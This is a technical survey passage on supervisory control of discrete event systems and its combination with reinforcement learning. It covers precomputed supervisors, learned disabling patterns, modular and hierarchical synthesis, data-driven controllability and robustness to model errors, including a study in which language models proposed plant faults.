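A designer usually computes the supervisor before training, from a model of the plant and a written specification, so that it can enforce the rules from the first training step. The agent then learns which of the permitted actions earn the most reward. Some researchers instead use learning to decide which events to disable. This takes less preparation, but the learner may have to cause some harm before it learns to prevent it.

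### Computing the limits first

In Neto's 2010 doctoral thesis from Lisbon, *Planning, Learning and Control Under Uncertainty Based on Discrete Event Systems*, the supervisor replaces a fixed plan. The designer rules out some of a robot's behaviour in advance, and the robot learns how to act within the behaviour that remains.

Neto models the task with stochastic timed automata, in which uncontrollable events occur after random delays. Controllable events, such as starting or stopping an action, occur as soon as the controller decides on them. Reinforcement learning improves the probabilities that the controller assigns to controllable events, within the supervisor's limits.

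Time is continuous in this model, so rewards lose value with elapsed time instead of with each step. If they lose value at 1% per second and an event's delay is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 seconds, the expected discount factor for that event is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.91. Controllable events take no time, so they add no discount. If a robot could start and stop an action forever without time passing, its total reward might not converge, so a convergence proof has to account for such loops. Neto derives conditions on the automaton under which learning converges, with and without full observation of events.

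In Neto's simulation, a robot moves around a mapped environment and interacts with a person. One supervisor keeps it from driving towards walls, and another regulates the interaction. Neto compares the rewards the robot accumulates under four supervisory arrangements. The robot would probably learn to avoid walls without a supervisor, so this comparison is better evidence about learning speed than about safety.

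In a Brazilian master's thesis, *Controle Flexível de Sistemas a Eventos Discretos Utilizando Simulação de Ambiente*, Zielinski (2021) divides the work in the same way for a simulated car plant. Each car can pass through a customisation area, which makes it more valuable but more likely to fail inspection. Before inspection, the agent also chooses whether the car will leave the line or go back for rework if it fails.

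The supervisor keeps the buffers from overflowing or running empty and tracks the type of each car. It leaves customisation and rework to the learner. A specification that limited rework would have to track how many times each car had been reworked, and Zielinski notes that the specification's size grows exponentially with the limit.

Zielinski tested ordinary SARSA and n-step SARSA, which passes rewards back over several steps at once. The agents trained for 10,000 episodes of ten cars each. The baseline used the same supervisor but chose randomly among the permitted events.

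| Test | Random choices | Learned choices | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA, nine failure rates | 120,892 | 160,725 | 33% |
| n-step SARSA, nine failure rates | 122,483 | 179,230 | 46% |
| n-step SARSA, 100 random scenarios | 24,022 | 217,736 | about ninefold |

Zielinski emphasises the ninefold gain, but it depends heavily on how little the baseline earned. In the random scenarios, an approved car earns between 20,000 and 40,000, a rejected one loses a similar amount, and failure rates range from 10% to 90%. Random choices make money in some scenarios and lose it in others, so their average profit is close to zero and almost any profit is large by comparison.

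Random choice is also a weak baseline. The learner did better than random choice, but probably worse than a simple fixed rule would have. In the tests with nine failure rates, a standard car earns 20,000 and passes inspection 90% of the time. Each round of rework costs 1,000, and most other events cost 10. A plant that never customised a car and always sent failures back for rework should therefore earn about 198,000 per ten cars, more than either learned policy earned on average. The same arithmetic gives about 124,000 for random choices, which is close to the measured baseline.

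The supervisor disabled every event that could make a buffer overflow, both during and after training, so an agent that learns poorly can cost the plant money but can't violate the specification.

### Learning what to disable

Yamasaki and Ushio wanted to avoid needing an exact specification. In their 2003 method, designers assign rewards to events and to control patterns, which are the sets of events a supervisor can enable at a given moment. The learner tries different patterns and settles on those that earn the most reward. This method and the theses by Neto and Zielinski all appeared before Raman and colleagues claimed to be the first to connect the two fields.

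Dony (2025), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for State Avoidance in Discrete Event Systems*, writes out an algorithm of this type. In outline, the value of enabling the pattern π in state s is

Q(s, π) = R(s, π) + Σ η(σ) · T(s, σ),

where the sum runs over the events σ in the pattern. R is the reward for the pattern itself, which can include a cost for disabling events. T(s, σ) is the learned value of the event and what follows it, and η(σ) is the estimated probability that σ comes next. The learner picks only the pattern, and the plant then generates one of the enabled events. Patterns that share an event also share its value T, so one observation improves many estimates. This helps because ten controllable events allow 1,024 patterns in each state.

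The size of the disabling cost matters a great deal. Suppose a robot has just turned right, and the learned values are 2 for "left", 4 for "forward" and −10 for a second "right". All enabled events are equally likely. The patterns then have these values:

| Cost per disabled event | Nothing disabled | "Right" disabled | "Right" and "left" disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1.5 | −1.3 | 1.5 | 1 |
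| 5 | −1.3 | −2 | −6 |

With a penalty of 1.5, the learner disables only the second right turn, as a maximally permissive supervisor would. With a penalty of 0.5, it also disables the harmless left turn, because going forward earns more reward. With a penalty of 5, it allows the second right turn. Instead of writing an exact rule, designers have to choose numbers that produce it.

The same group extended the approach. Yamasaki and Ushio's *Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems Based on Reinforcement Learning* uses several local supervisors that learn to control a system jointly. Yamasaki, Taniguchi and Ushio's *Reinforcement Learning of Optimal Supervisor Based on Language Measure* connects the learned values to a numerical measure of how good a language's strings are.

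*Reinforcement Learning of Optimal Supervisor based on the Worst-Case Behavior* (Kajiwara and Yamasaki, 2010) values a pattern by its most undesirable event, because an average can hide a rare disaster. In the example, any pattern that includes the second right turn would have a value of −10 before disabling costs, however rarely the robot turned right. Every pattern includes the uncontrollable events, so a harmful one gives the whole state a low value, and the learner has a reason to act earlier to avoid that state. This resembles the way the synthesis loop deletes states, except that the learner must first experience the harmful event.

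An earlier version of Dony's paper, Dony and Yang (2025), describes its method as a supervisor combined with a learner, but no one computes a supervisor in advance. Its example has three ordinary states and one forbidden state. In state 2, event a leads to the forbidden state, which carries a penalty of 1,000 points. Event b is uncontrollable, so the learner can enable either {b} or {a, b}. After 10,000 episodes, {a, b} had a value of −628 and all other patterns had a value of 0, so the learner correctly found that it should disable a.

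This is clear from the state diagram. Dony and Yang say their method outperforms ordinary reinforcement learning, but they report no comparison. Both versions also cover events that the learner can't observe. In the later version's worked example, the probabilities of the four possible states add up to 1.29 instead of 1.

### Why synthesis becomes too large

If a model and a specification are available, synthesis looks clearly preferable to learning what to disable, but the number of states is an obstacle. Suppose each machine in a production line can be idle, working or down, and a buffer that holds one part sits between each pair of neighbours. Each additional machine adds another buffer and multiplies the number of joint states by 3 × 2 = 6.

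| Machines | States in the joint model | States in separate models, one per buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 3,888 | 72 |
| 10 | about 30 million | 162 |
| 20 | about 1.8 quadrillion | 342 |

Modular design makes the models smaller, as the last column shows. Designers compute a separate supervisor for each rule and include only the components that share events with that rule. A buffer involves only the two machines next to it, so each model has 18 states however long the line is.

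Each supervisor enforces its own rule, but together they may block. Liu, Cai and Cai (2025), in *Markov Clustering based Fully Automated Nonblocking Hierarchical Supervisory Control*, resolve such conflicts with coordinators, which are additional supervisors whose only task is to remove blocking states. A single coordinator for a large system could be as hard to compute as one big supervisor, so they work upwards in levels:

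1. They group supervisors whose rules involve many of the same components.
2. They check each group for blocking and add a coordinator if necessary.
3. They replace each group with a simpler model that leaves out events irrelevant to the other groups.
4. They group the simpler models and repeat the process until one group is left.

The simplification must preserve enough information about whether tasks can still finish. If it does, the complete hierarchy is provably nonblocking. The more loosely the parts of the system interact, the smaller the separate models can be. If every rule involved every machine, they would be as large as the joint model.

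Learning can also speed up synthesis. *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) belongs to a line of work in which the program builds the joint model piece by piece and a learned policy picks which part to explore next. A bad choice should slow synthesis without making the supervisor unsafe, provided that the synthesis algorithm still checks its solution.

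### Learning to coordinate the supervisors

Yang, Tan and Feng (2025), in *Nonblocking Modular Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (the first author is a different Yang), combine the two approaches. They compute the modular supervisors and use learning only to keep them from blocking one another:

1. They compute a supervisor for each rule from the components it involves.
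2. They turn the supervised system into a Markov decision process in which each action stands for one controllable event. Choosing an action enables that event and all uncontrollable ones, and each of these that is possible is equally likely to occur.
3. Q-learning estimates a value for every controllable event in every state. Reaching a marked state earns a reward, and a deadlock brings a penalty.
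4. In each state, K-means clustering splits the events into a group with high values and a group with low values. The final supervisor enables the first group and disables the second.

K-means groups numbers so that each lies close to its group's average. If all the values in a state are negative, the supervisor disables every controllable event. If the values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, have a spread below a threshold δ, the supervisor skips the clustering and enables every event that the modular supervisors permit. A higher δ therefore makes the supervisor more permissive.

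Yang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. One is a transfer line with two machines, a testing unit and two buffers, where rejected parts return to the first buffer. The other is a workcell with five automated vehicles and eight modular supervisors. Both systems can deadlock under the modular supervisors alone. The baseline is the group's earlier method, which enables at most two controllable events at a time. The table gives the number of states each supervised system can reach.

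| System | Earlier learning method | With clustering | Full synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer line | 56 | 72 | 72 |
| Vehicles | 481 | 3,558 | 4,406 |

The new method matches full synthesis on the transfer line and reaches 81% of the states full synthesis reaches in the vehicle system. It also trained in about 300 episodes on the transfer line, while the earlier method took more than 400. The number of reachable states is only a rough measure of freedom, because two supervisors can reach the same states but permit different events in them.

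A high value is some evidence that an event should be enabled. The event with the highest value stays enabled unless all the values are negative, so the route that follows the highest-valued events usually remains available. If that route can lead to a marked state from every state the supervised system can reach, the system is nonblocking.

But the values are averages, so, like the safety scores in automaton-constrained Q-learning, they can be high for an event that sometimes ends in a deadlock. Similarly, once Dony and Yang added small rewards for ordinary moves to their example, the pattern that could lead to the forbidden state had a value of 18.5, compared with 68.5 for the safe one. A rule that enabled every pattern with a positive value would have permitted both.

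The method can also disable harmless events. A safe detour has a lower value than the direct route, so it may end up in the wrong group. Rescaling makes this more likely, because the values 90, 89.9 and 89.8 have the same spread after rescaling as 90, 50 and 10, and can therefore be split in the same way.

Yang and colleagues deal with the risk of blocking by testing. They raise δ as far as they can before the supervised system blocks, which gives 0.88 for the transfer line and 0.32 for the vehicles. The thresholds differ so much that a value from one system would be no guide to another. (The published formula also doesn't fit all the reported numbers. The standard deviation of three values between 0 and 1 can't reach 0.6, but Yang and colleagues report 0.77 for one state.)

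The test is conclusive only if it covers every state the supervised system can reach, which requires some of the computation that learning was supposed to avoid. Both systems were small enough for full synthesis, so the experiments don't show that the method works on systems too large for it.

A wrong value can stop production or restrict it needlessly. It can't cause a violation of the specification, such as a buffer overflow, because the modular supervisors still disable any action that would break their rules.

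### When designers have only data

All these guarantees assume a correct model of the plant, or at least of the part that matters to the rule. Liu and colleagues, whose approach uses recorded event strings and a list of impossible ones, give an exact test of whether such data can replace the model. Let K be the set of recorded, completed tasks that meet the specification, and let D⁻ be the set of strings that the designers know the plant can't produce. The data are sufficient if and only if K is not empty and

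K̄Σu ⊆ K̄ ∪ D⁻.

Without a model, designers have to assume that any uncontrollable event can happen at any time unless they have grounds to exclude it. So after every prefix of a string in K, each uncontrollable event must either keep the plant within K̄ or be known to be impossible there. Ordinary controllability applies this requirement only to events that the plant can generate.

In the robot example, suppose K contains the routes adf and bcf. These have seven beginnings, counting the empty string and the full routes. The uncontrollable disturbance d is permitted after a, because ad is the start of adf. Designers can build a supervisor that works for every plant consistent with the data if and only if they know that d can't occur after any of the other six beginnings.

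Suppose instead that K contains acb and bcf, and that the designers have seen the disturbance carry the robot into the danger zone after ac. The test fails, and more observations of the same routes can't make it pass. The test would fail even if the designers hadn't seen the disturbance after ac, because nobody knows whether it can occur directly after a.

More data can make a sufficient set insufficient, because each new route in K adds beginnings after which designers have to account for every uncontrollable event. If the test fails, Liu and colleagues compute the largest part of the specification for which the data are sufficient.

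Designers can't get D⁻ from an agent's training log, so they need another source, such as the physics of the machine. The recorded data are also finite, so the supervisor has to stop the robot at the end of the longest recorded route. That is acceptable for a single trip, but not for a production line that should run for weeks.

### When the model is wrong

A supervisor tracks the plant's state using a model of what each event does. If an event has a different effect, the tracked state no longer matches the actual one, and the supervisor may enable a dangerous event. Shields depend on their models in the same way.

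*NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, from June 2026, examines which model errors a supervisor can tolerate. It represents an error as a set of transitions that the real plant has and the model lacks. The supervisor is robust to the error if the plant still obeys the safety rule with those transitions added.

Even a tiny system has too many possible errors to check them all. A machine with a buffer for one part has 6 joint states and 3 events, which allow 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 transitions. The model contains 7 of them. The other 101 can be present or absent in any combination, which gives 2^101 possible errors, or about 2.5 × 10^30. Most make no physical sense, such as a machine that delivers parts it never received.

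The researchers therefore gave two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a description of each system and asked for realistic faults. A conventional program then tested every combination of the proposed transitions. For the machine and buffer, GPT-5.2 proposed 18 transitions, and the supervisor tolerated 15 of them together. In one that it didn't tolerate, a part stays in the buffer after an attempt to release it. The supervisor then treats the buffer as empty and admits another part, and the buffer overflows.

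Another test used a model of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients overdoses, some of them fatal. The researchers found that the machine's control logic tolerates an operator who presses "enter" repeatedly, but not one who selects the electron beam by mistake and then changes the selection. They identify this weakness as the race condition (an error that depends on the timing of events) that caused the real accidents.

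The program's results are exact for the faults on the list, but the lists contained errors. The researchers judged by hand that 89% of GPT-5.2's proposals for the machine and buffer were physically possible, compared with 54% of Claude's. An impossible fault mainly wastes computing time. Claude's list had 26 transitions, and the program couldn't finish testing their combinations within 24 hours.

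A missing fault is more dangerous because nobody tests for it. For a communication protocol, GPT-5.2 proposed 10 physically possible faults and Claude proposed 60, but only 5 appeared on both lists. GPT-5.2 therefore missed at least 55 physically possible faults, which the robustness result computed from its list does not cover.
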